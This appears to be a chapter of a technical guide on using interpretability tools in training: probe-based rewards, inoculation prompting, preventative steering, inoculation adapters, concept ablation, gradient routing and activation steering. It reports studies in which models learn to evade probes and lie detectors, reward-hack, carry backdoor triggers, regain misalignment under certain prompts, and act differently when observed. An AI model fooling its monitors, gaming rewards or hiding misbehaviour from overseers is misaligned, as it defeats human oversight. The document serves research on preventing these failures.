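A concept score can also serve as the main reward. This is attractive when a behaviour is expensive to check, like the accuracy of a long answer. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights to correct its own hallucinations, meaning factual claims that it had made up. They worked as follows:

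1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the factual claims in the answers and checked them with web search.
2. The researchers trained two probes on these labels, one to find claims in a text and one to predict whether a claim was hallucinated.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma received a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
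4. Another probe scored the result. There was one for retractions and one for corrections, both trained to imitate Gemini's grades.
5. RL used this score as the reward, multiplied by ratings of clarity and relevance from the original Gemma model.

With the probes, computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything with web search. The probes also made better use of the information in Gemma than its own written judgements did. When the researchers picked the best of 256 attempted corrections, picking by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than picking by Gemma's own grades.

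Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of this came from how the researchers used the model after training. Fewer hallucinations in the trained model's ordinary answers accounted for 10 percentage points, and the corrections accounted for another 13. The remaining 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still generating it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and chose among them. Without insertion, the trained model cut hallucinations by 31%, about as much as an untrained Gemma did with the same probes and inserted corrections.

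The 10-point improvement seems genuine. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, and the largest drop was two points on a test of general knowledge. But the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and the model handled 42% of the ones they caught badly. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any errors it makes consistently would affect both.

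### When training fools the probe

The main objection to training on a probe's score is that the model may change the activations the probe reads without changing its behaviour. Take the earlier flattery vector, (0, 4, 1). An activation of (2, 5, 1) scores 21 along it, and an activation of (7, 0, 1) scores only 1. If training moves the information about flattery from the second number to the first, and later layers learn to read it there, the score falls while the model flatters as much as before, and the probe no longer detects it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) notes that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

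*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on models that complied with harmful requests, including a Llama model whose refusals had been removed. The researchers penalised activations that a probe classified as harmful, and added a KL penalty on ordinary instructions to protect the model's other abilities. When the probe was kept fixed, the activations soon moved to the harmless side of its boundary, but the model remained harmful.

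When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially. The same method made a Qwen model more honest when prompts pressured it to contradict its own beliefs. After training, new probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the models' activations, so the training had not hidden these concepts.

The new behaviour was sometimes strange, however. The Llama model rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as harmless. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it said a "bomb" could be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe penalised harmful content but did not specify what the model should do instead.

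How the score enters training also seems to matter. Wehner and Fritz compared two uses of a toxicity probe on a Gemma model with a billion weights. In supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, they added the score of a fixed probe to the loss. This reduced the share of toxic responses only slightly, from 38% without the penalty to 35% with it. In DPO, they used the probe only to select the most toxic of five responses as the rejected response and the least toxic as the chosen one. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%.

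Probes that Wehner and Fritz trained after DPO could still recognise toxicity, ranking a toxic response above a non-toxic one 93% of the time. After DPO with labels from an ordinary text classifier, the figure was only 77%, although that training reduced toxicity slightly more, to 11%. They suggest that learning to tell the two responses apart makes the model more likely to preserve the features the probe uses. They ran each experiment only once, and the results were noisy.

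Other studies have also found mixed results. Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector could make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on factors such as the detector's accuracy and the training algorithm. Their detector mostly tracked whether a response was true, but it also relied on irrelevant cues, which they could exploit with a response written by hand. Wehner and Fritz also cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that RL taught models to evade simple linear probes but not probes that use attention or take the maximum over tokens.

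Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent evasion by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, rather than freezing only the probes. The frozen copy processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can raise its reward only by changing that text, not just its activations. The DPO formula above has the same protection if the starting model computes s, because the responses in the dataset are also fixed.

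After training, the reward probes chose corrections equally well whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's. Goodfire, the company that did this work, reports that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of RL. Text that only appears correct from the activations of the frozen original could still earn a high reward, which is one reason to rate clarity and relevance too. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the method might eventually fail with longer training.

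Developers also need a way to check for evasion after training. Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability techniques for training and a different set for testing. Wehner and Fritz found that training new probes after fine-tuning usually restored good detection, so using ten probes instead of one during training had little practical benefit. But new probes require labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to obtain for toxicity, which is visible in the text, but much harder to obtain for deception, where developers would most want to rely on a probe.

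## Supplying or removing the unwanted trait during training

A penalty on the reward or the loss works against data that still train the model towards the unwanted trait, and the model can sometimes reduce the penalty without changing its behaviour. A developer can instead leave the data and the loss unchanged and supply the trait from outside the weights, so that training puts little pressure on the weights to encode it. In inoculation prompting, the developer supplies the trait through a prompt during training and removes the prompt afterwards.

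A steering vector or a separately trained adapter can supply the unwanted trait during training in place of the prompt. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes the trait from the activations during training. Gradient routing lets the model learn the trait, but mainly in weights that the developer can delete afterwards.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups published this method under the same name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned a Qwen base model with 7 billion weights on Python solutions that passed the one visible test case by returning its expected answer directly. The table shows how inoculation changes such an example. The problem is invented, but the added instruction paraphrases one they used.

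| | Ordinary training | Inoculated training |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Write a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Test case: for 3 and 7 it returns 7. | The same request, plus an instruction to write code that passes this one test and gives wrong results for anything else |
| Response to imitate | A function that returns 7 for any input | The same function |
| Request in later use | No added instruction | No added instruction |

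Inoculated models hacked less than ordinarily fine-tuned models and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four inoculation prompts, they solved more than the original model had, although every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as one against writing C#, helped much less, so using different prompts in training and in use does not by itself explain the result.

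In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) separated two traits that always occurred together in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and the model then answered unrelated questions the same way. When every training example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but without the capitals. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, because the Spanish prompt also reduced its use of capitals. This did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

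To see why this works, suppose the original model would begin an answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.1%, and the system prompt raises this to 95%. The usual loss pushes a token with probability p upwards in proportion to 1 − p, so the prompt reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.999 to 0.05. The prompt doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards them stays strong. Tan and colleagues observed this pattern in the Qwen model during training. Capitalised English answers quickly became very likely, while the probability of Spanish answers in ordinary type soon levelled off.

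Bhalla and colleagues express the condition in terms of the exponential tilt. With P for the inoculation prompt and s(y) for the trait's score, the prompt accounts for the trait if

log p₀(y | P) − log p₀(y) ≈ λs(y)

The prompt therefore multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(λs(y)). Suppose that fitting the data requires multiplying these probabilities by exp(w(y) + λs(y)), where w is what the developer wants to teach. The prompt already provides the factor exp(λs(y)), so training has to provide only exp(w(y)), which remains when the prompt is removed. This argument assumes that what the model learns under the prompt carries over unchanged to other prompts, which later experiments have shown is only partly true.

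The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in the arts. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost disappeared in all three cases. The models kept the narrow behaviour and still wrote insecure code without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice rather than coding errors. The method suits a developer who wants to teach the narrow task without causing broader misalignment, but not one who wants to stop the model from learning that task.

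### Choosing a prompt

Inoculation seems to affect what the prompt describes and little else. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on responses that praised users' correct solutions to arithmetic problems, and the model learned to agree with incorrect solutions too. Telling the model during training to praise the user reduced its later praise but mostly did not reduce the false agreement. Telling it to behave as if the solution was correct did. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal, since changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit.

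The description can be quite general, however. Tan and colleagues built a dataset with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. It had 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special string and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. A prompt describing an assistant that turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, so the developer did not have to know the string or which examples contained it. A prompt describing an evil assistant without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

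Wichers and colleagues recommend trying prompts on the original model and picking the one that elicits the most unwanted behaviour. Across four experiments, the correlation between how much unwanted behaviour a prompt elicited and how well it worked for inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule is better at ruling out weak prompts than at ranking strong ones. In the arithmetic experiment, three prompts elicited plenty of false agreement but still inoculated poorly.

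The rule also requires a model that responds to the prompt at all. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, constructed three cases where this was a problem:

- A Llama model learned to answer in French written in a cipher. The original model could not use the cipher even with full instructions.
- A Qwen model learned to write hate speech in capitals. Its safety training made it refuse when a prompt asked for hate speech.
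- A Gemma base model, which follows instructions unreliably, learned to flatter users in capitals.

Whether the first part of each pairing was wanted or unwanted depended on the experiment. French and capitals were the traits to keep. Inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods in these cases.

One result from Wichers and colleagues does not fit this explanation. None of their prompts made the Qwen base model hack before training, yet training with those prompts reduced hacking. The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning. Riché and Warncke (2026), cited by Riché and colleagues, offer another possible explanation. They argue that a fixed prompt makes everything the model learns partly dependent on that prompt, including traits the prompt does not mention. Some of the apparent success would then come from removing the familiar prompt. The poor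 results with unrelated instructions suggest that this effect does not fully explain the success.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both of the original studies used only supervised fine-tuning. The best-known use in RL comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a production training setup at Anthropic in which models that learned to reward-hack also became broadly misaligned. According to Riché and colleagues, a prompt that presented hacking as acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model could still learn to hack, but doing so had less effect on the rest of its behaviour.

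RL adds a difficulty because the model generates its own training responses. Suppose it hacks in 2 of every 100 attempts, and a prompt that allows hacking raises this to 40. The prompt makes each hack less surprising, but there are now 20 times as many hacks for the reward to reinforce, and fewer honest solutions.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy called recontextualisation, which Riché and colleagues describe. It uses different prompts for generating a response and for learning from it:

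1. The model generates responses under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour.
2. Before the weight update, the developer replaces that prompt with one that encourages it.
3. The model is then updated as though it had written the responses under the second prompt.

The first prompt keeps hacks rare, and the second accounts for those that occur anyway.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model may still have the trait and show it only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues noticed that various system prompts could bring misalignment back after inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that these prompts need not ask for anything bad. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Under these prompts, the inoculated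 models gave misaligned answers, but the original model and models trained on secure code did not.

Another experiment mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses when asked to answer in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculating system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never gave their name as Hitler when they had no system prompt.

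Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate in those nine models to nearly 100%, compared with the original 31%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back, despite being an instruction against it. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never named Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, worked much better, since only prompts very close to it restored the behaviour.

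Training on insecure-code examples set in a security course, which had seemed to prevent broad misalignment, has the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions inside a request for class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the effect depends on the model.

Unlike RL, these experiments mostly trained a model on responses it had not written. Dubiński and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. They first discarded every response containing a word that began with "a", because the model would otherwise have had almost nothing to learn. Under the inoculation prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% for a version trained on Qwen's answers. Prompts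 with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Other common remedies also leave hidden misalignment, so this is not a reason to avoid inoculation in particular. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with four times as much ordinary conversation, it appeared safe on the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of them were misaligned. As with Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking model, the clean data had taught the model when not to show a trait. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, leaving 0.41% of answers misaligned under the same prompt.

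Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. It increased compliance with explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of the two, a Qwen 2.5 base model, also complied more often with harmful requests in general. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with its usual prompt would miss these effects. The test should at least include the inoculation prompt, its negation and harmless prompts with similar wording.

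### Preventative steering

A steering vector can supply a trait without relying on the model to follow an instruction. In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer computes the unwanted trait's vector v and replaces the activation h at one layer with

h + αv

throughout fine-tuning, with a positive α. The developer leaves the vector out when the model is in use.

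A simplified calculation shows what this does. Suppose that fitting the training responses requires the activation to move by 5v from where it is in the original model. Without steering, the change to the weights has to produce all of that movement. With steering, it has to produce only (5 − α)v:

| Strength α | Movement left for the weights | Trait after the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5v | As strong as in the training data |
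| 2 | 3v | Weaker, but above the original level |
| 5 | none | At the original level |
| 8 | −3v | Below the original level |

Real networks are not this linear, so researchers have to find the right strength by experiment. When Riché and colleagues reimplemented the method, α = 5 worked better than α = 1.

Subtracting the vector v from a finished model's activations also suppresses a trait, but the developer has to do it for every token the model generates. Preventative steering adds no computation after training. It also lets the weights adapt to the task while the vector is present, so training can compensate for the disturbance the vector causes. The drawback is that the model learns the task with the vector and then has to perform it without the vector.

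Reversing the sign of α can teach a wanted trait more strongly. Bhalla and colleagues steer against the wanted trait during training, which makes the training responses less likely under the model and so leaves more for the weights to learn. They also planted unwanted traits, such as overconfidence and cheerfulness, in a Llama model's training data and steered towards them during training. This substantially reduced the traits in the trained model, as did inoculation prompting.

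In Riché and colleagues' three difficult cases, preventative steering worked for the cipher and the hate speech but failed for the base model's flattery. The method therefore depends less on prompts than inoculation prompting does, though it still uses them to obtain the vector. The standard recipe compares responses that show the trait with responses that don't, and discards pairs in which the prompts failed to produce this difference. This filter removed every pair in all three cases, so the researchers had to relax it and use the pairs with the largest difference.

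### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues avoid the need for a prompt by training the trait into a LoRA adapter. The method has three steps:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze that adapter and attach it to the model. Train a second adapter, the task adapter, on the real data, which contain both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and use the model with only the task adapter.

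For an input x to one weight matrix W₀, the output during the second step is

W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Here B₁A₁ is the frozen inoculation adapter and B₂A₂ is the task adapter, the only part that training changes. The finished model computes W₀x + B₂A₂x.

In one experiment, the task data consisted of dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The researchers wanted a Qwen model to learn French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary requests unrelated to sport, with answers that another model had rewritten to be flagrantly misaligned. The finished model was less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompting and responded in French about as often. In most experiments, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of task training, as one would expect if the adapter already accounted for part of the data.

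The cipher experiment is the most striking, because the task data contained no readable French. The cipher moves the first letter of each word forward by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8 and so on, which turns "oui" into "vcr". An inoculation adapter trained on enciphered answers supplied the cipher, and the task adapter learned French. Without the inoculation adapter, the model learned French mostly in its enciphered form. Inoculation adapters also suppressed the hate speech, and they were the only method that even partly suppressed flattery in the base model. In the flattery case, a temporary adapter first had to teach the base model to follow instructions, or the inoculation adapter would have learned that ability along with the flattery.

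The adapter's effect depends on the trait it was trained on. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect. One trained on an unrelated trait helped somewhat, perhaps because what the model learned again depended on a cue that later disappeared. It made little difference whether the inoculation data resembled the task data, so a developer could probably reuse one adapter for several tasks.

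The basic method tends to suppress some of the wanted trait as well, and Riché and colleagues designed two variants to prevent this. The **gated** variant learns how strongly to apply the inoculation adapter to each token. It computes a list of numbers between 0 and 1,

g = σ(Gx + c)

where σ is the logistic function and training adjusts G and c. An adapter of rank 32 passes its input through 32 intermediate numbers, and the gate multiplies each of them by its own entry in g:

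B₁(g ⊙ A₁x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Every gate starts half open, at 0.5, and learns 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so it can settle before the task adapter picks up the unwanted trait. The **complementary-gated** variant also multiplies the task adapter's intermediate numbers by 1 − g, so the task adapter contributes less and learns less where the inoculation adapter is strong.

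Across nine experiments, the gated variants kept more of the wanted trait than the basic adapter but suppressed less of the unwanted one, though the uncertainty was large. They were also more likely to leave triggers. Riché and colleagues tested three of the setups with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the task data. Inoculation prompting left many strong triggers, and the basic adapter left none that they could find. The gated variant left a few weak triggers, and the complementary-gated variant left several clear ones, though these were still much weaker than those from prompting.

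There is good reason to expect fewer triggers with an inoculation adapter than with an inoculation prompt. A user can always type a sentence that resembles the prompt, but if the model learns to show the trait only when the adapter is present, no user can supply that cue after the adapter is removed. An automated auditor also searched for harmful triggers in two of the setups and found none in the basic or gated versions that the original model did not already have. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, because a search can miss a trigger.

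### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed removing the trait during training instead of supplying it. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), first looks for directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. Riché and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task data and record how its activations change.
2. Break the changes into a few main directions, using either an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.
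3. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and pick the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it with those directions removed from its activations at several layers.

If the columns of a matrix Q are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to one another, the fourth step replaces each activation h with

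h − QQᵀh

For example, with a single direction q = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and an activation h = (2, 5, 1), the activation's component along q is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6q leaves (2, 1.32, −1.76), whose component along q is zero. Later layers cannot use the concept in this form, and no gradient passes back along q, so training cannot lower the loss by strengthening it. The developer stops removing the directions after training.

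Preventative steering adds the trait's direction during training, so the model can fit the data without learning the trait itself. CAFT removes the same direction, but training still rewards the trait and only one way of expressing it is blocked. Goodfire's objection to deleting the pirate direction from training updates therefore applies to CAFT as well, since the model may find another way to fit the data.

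The objection is aimed at editing gradients, and Goodfire names CAFT among the methods that inspired its own work. CAFT is stricter than editing gradients because it removes the direction from the computation itself, but the reasoning still applies. If flattery lowers the loss, training can encode it along a direction outside Q or use it at a layer where CAFT removes nothing. How soon this happens probably depends on how completely Q captures the concept and how long training lasts.

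The retests by Riché and colleagues are consistent with this concern but do not settle it. In the three cases where prompts failed, CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting and worse than the adapters, and it did not suppress the base model's flattery. Their version of CAFT took its directions from the inoculation adapter instead of a model fine-tuned on the task, and a language model chose which directions to remove. The results could therefore be due to a poor choice of directions or to the model finding a way around them.

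### Gradient routing

Gradient routing does not prevent a model from learning something. It controls which weights do the learning, so that the developer can delete them later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by multiplying gradients by a mask m that depends on the training example. For an activation a, they compute

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the model's output doesn't change, but the gradient that flows back through a is m times its usual size. With m = 1, the weights that produce a learn normally, and with m = 0 they learn nothing through a from that example.

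To remove a subject from a model, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons and train the model from scratch. On text about the unwanted subject, they direct learning into the extra neurons and reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of the same layers. They then delete the extra neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair the damage this causes.

Cloud and colleagues found that the chosen neurons also learn related material that nobody had labelled. Without this effect, routing would have little advantage over filtering. They trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the word "California" to a single number in its activations. That number came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento as well, although the researchers had not routed those words. They call this **absorption**. In their explanation, routed examples create a useful feature in the chosen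 place, and the model uses that feature on unlabelled examples too, which reduces the prediction errors that would otherwise lead it to learn the same thing elsewhere.

Absorption makes routing attractive when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about trees and forests from a small model. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed the subject better than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. The model also became worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

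In a model with 700 million weights, researchers routed the training updates for 20 words related to virology, such as "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on biology documents and by 1.9 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage was not limited to biology. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and retrained it on two biology documents. The loss on biology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement hardly changed the result, which suggests that the neurons had stored information beyond those words.

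Routing can also separate behaviours in RL. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to either of two squares on a small grid, a diamond they wanted it to reach and a ghost they didn't. They could see which square it reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell when it was observed. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when observed but to walk to a nearby ghost otherwise. With routing, the observed episodes trained separate parts of the network for the two squares, and the researchers then used only the diamond part. With 5% of the squares observed, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation. The setting is very simple, and a language model's traits may not separate into parts that still work alone.

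Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that masks the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. This lets the rest of the gradient flow normally and gives tighter control over which weights change. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and treat the training documents in three ways:

| Documents | Reserved weights while the model reads | Weights that learn |
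|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |

The second row prepares the model to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero for good after training.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes into the other weights by training a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then trying to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million weights.

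They also tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any level of performance on other subjects, the routed model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

After routing, a model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model, the same as after the stricter filter. After RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject, it needed only 13 million. Routing therefore seems to prevent the knowledge from forming in the remaining weights, while RMU mostly hides it.

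One training run also produces two models, since the developer can keep a copy with the reserved weights intact for trusted users such as medical researchers. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models in these experiments predicted text, because they were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. The researchers expect that a routed model could use biology supplied in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could.

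## Steering or editing a model after training

All the methods so far need at least one training run. A developer with a finished model can instead steer it by changing its activations while it runs, or edit its stored weights. The developer can also write a prompt, as OpenAI did when it told Codex not to mention goblins. Prompting takes almost no effort, so steering is worth using only if it works better than a prompt or adds something to it.

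### Three ways to change an activation

**Adding a steering vector** v changes the activation h to h + αv, where a negative α weakens the trait that v represents. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes v from multiple-choice questions, pairing each question once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the answer that doesn't. The two versions differ only in the answer, so differences in response length cannot affect v, as they can when v is computed from whole responses.

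**Projecting a direction out** removes whatever the activation contains along v, as concept ablation fine-tuning does during training. The developer first divides v by its length to get a direction of length 1, u = v/‖v‖, as in *Selective Steering* (2026), and then computes

h − (u·h)u

For example, if v = (3, 4), its length is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The table compares subtracting 0.4v with projecting out u for three activations that contain different amounts of the trait.

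| Activation | Amount along u | After subtracting 0.4v | Amount left | After projecting out | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, so it leaves some of the trait in the second activation and pushes the third, which had none, in the opposite direction. Projection changes each activation by an amount that depends on how much of the trait it contains, but cannot push the trait below zero.

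**Setting an SAE feature to a fixed value**, or clamping it, uses the SAE's two halves. In the standard form that Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, sets out, an encoder computes the features f from the activation and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here φ is a nonlinear function that helps to keep most features at zero. Changing feature i from its current value fᵢ to a chosen value c changes the rebuilt activation by (c − fᵢ)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec. Using the rebuilt activation itself would lose the part that the SAE fails to reproduce, so the developer adds only the change to the original:

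h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

With c = 10, the developer adds 7dᵢ at a token where the feature's value is 3, and 10dᵢ at a token where the feature is inactive. Setting c = 0 removes the feature wherever it is active and leaves other tokens unchanged.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

A change in the last layers can influence little of the model's computation, while a change in the first layers comes before the model has formed many abstract concepts. Researchers therefore usually try several layers and often settle near the middle. Morise steered an 8-billion-weight Llama model at its 17th layer. In a 42-layer Gemma model, steering worked at both layer 20 and layer 31, so the choice may not need to be exact.

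Morise's task was to make the model ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives, without naming the type in the prompt. Stronger steering produced a larger share of questions of the intended type, but at high strengths the questions became less fluent. For four of the seven types, the best setting produced the right type more than 90% of the time, but for one it reached only about 60%. Steering beat a written instruction for most types, but the comparison favoured steering, because each steering score was the best over many strengths and the instruction was a single fixed prompt.

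The effect of a given α depends on the lengths of the vector and the activations. *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous website about steering experiments, accounts for this by scaling each vector relative to r, the median length of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation.

A steering vector can also have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, each at a different strength. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. These results show that a test at one strength can't be relied on at another, and that two vectors that work separately also need to be tested together. Because he trained the vectors to behave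 this way, the results don't show how often this happens with ordinary vectors.

Most methods steer every token the model generates, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) develops an approach that steers only the prompt's tokens. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering both the user's question and the response with steering the response alone, and found little difference. How strongly they steered each token mattered more.

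### AxBench and the gap between steering and prompting

Wu and colleagues published AxBench in 2025 to compare steering with simpler ways of controlling a model. The two subsets that later studies mostly use each contain 500 concepts, taken from the descriptions of randomly chosen SAE features in a Gemma model. If the concept is programming, for example, the prompting method puts an instruction to mention programming constructs before an unrelated question, such as how to make a cake. The other methods have to make the model mention them without that instruction.

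Each concept has 72 training examples, five for validation and five for testing. A language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question. The final score is their harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the final score zero, so a method can't do well by expressing the concept while ignoring the question.

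The table gives the original results and some later ones, as Heyman and Vandeputte report them.

| Method | Gemma, 2 billion weights | Gemma, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Original benchmark* | | |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.714 | no figure |
| LoRA adapter | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-of-means steering vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
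| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| *Later methods* | | |
| Steering vector with an improved training objective | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer (a second network writes the intervention) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitation of a prompt, at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting beat every other method in the original benchmark. The SAE result was especially disappointing because the concepts came from SAE features. One likely reason is that researchers describe a feature by the text that activates it, and that description may not match what the model writes when they strengthen the feature. Morise cites two studies in which more interpretable features were not reliably more useful for steering.

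Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, the SAE scored nearly as well as the LoRA adapter. That still left it well behind prompting, which had beaten LoRA on both models. Using labels also gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they need none. Goodfire once promoted feature steering as more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning, but it deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface in February 2026, according to an update to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

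### Steering that imitates a prompt

If prompts control a model so well, it makes sense to look at what they do to its activations and copy that. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this as follows:

1. They asked a question together with an instruction such as "be sycophantic", and recorded the response.
2. They ran the model over the same response twice, once with the instruction in front and once without it.
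3. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, token by token.

The difference is exactly what a steering method would have to add to reproduce the prompt's effect. It turned out to be large for some tokens and close to zero for many others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

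Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match those under the prompt. The method does not steer tokens for which w·h + b is negative. Training uses only coherent responses in which the prompt worked, so steering could in principle work better than the prompt it imitates.

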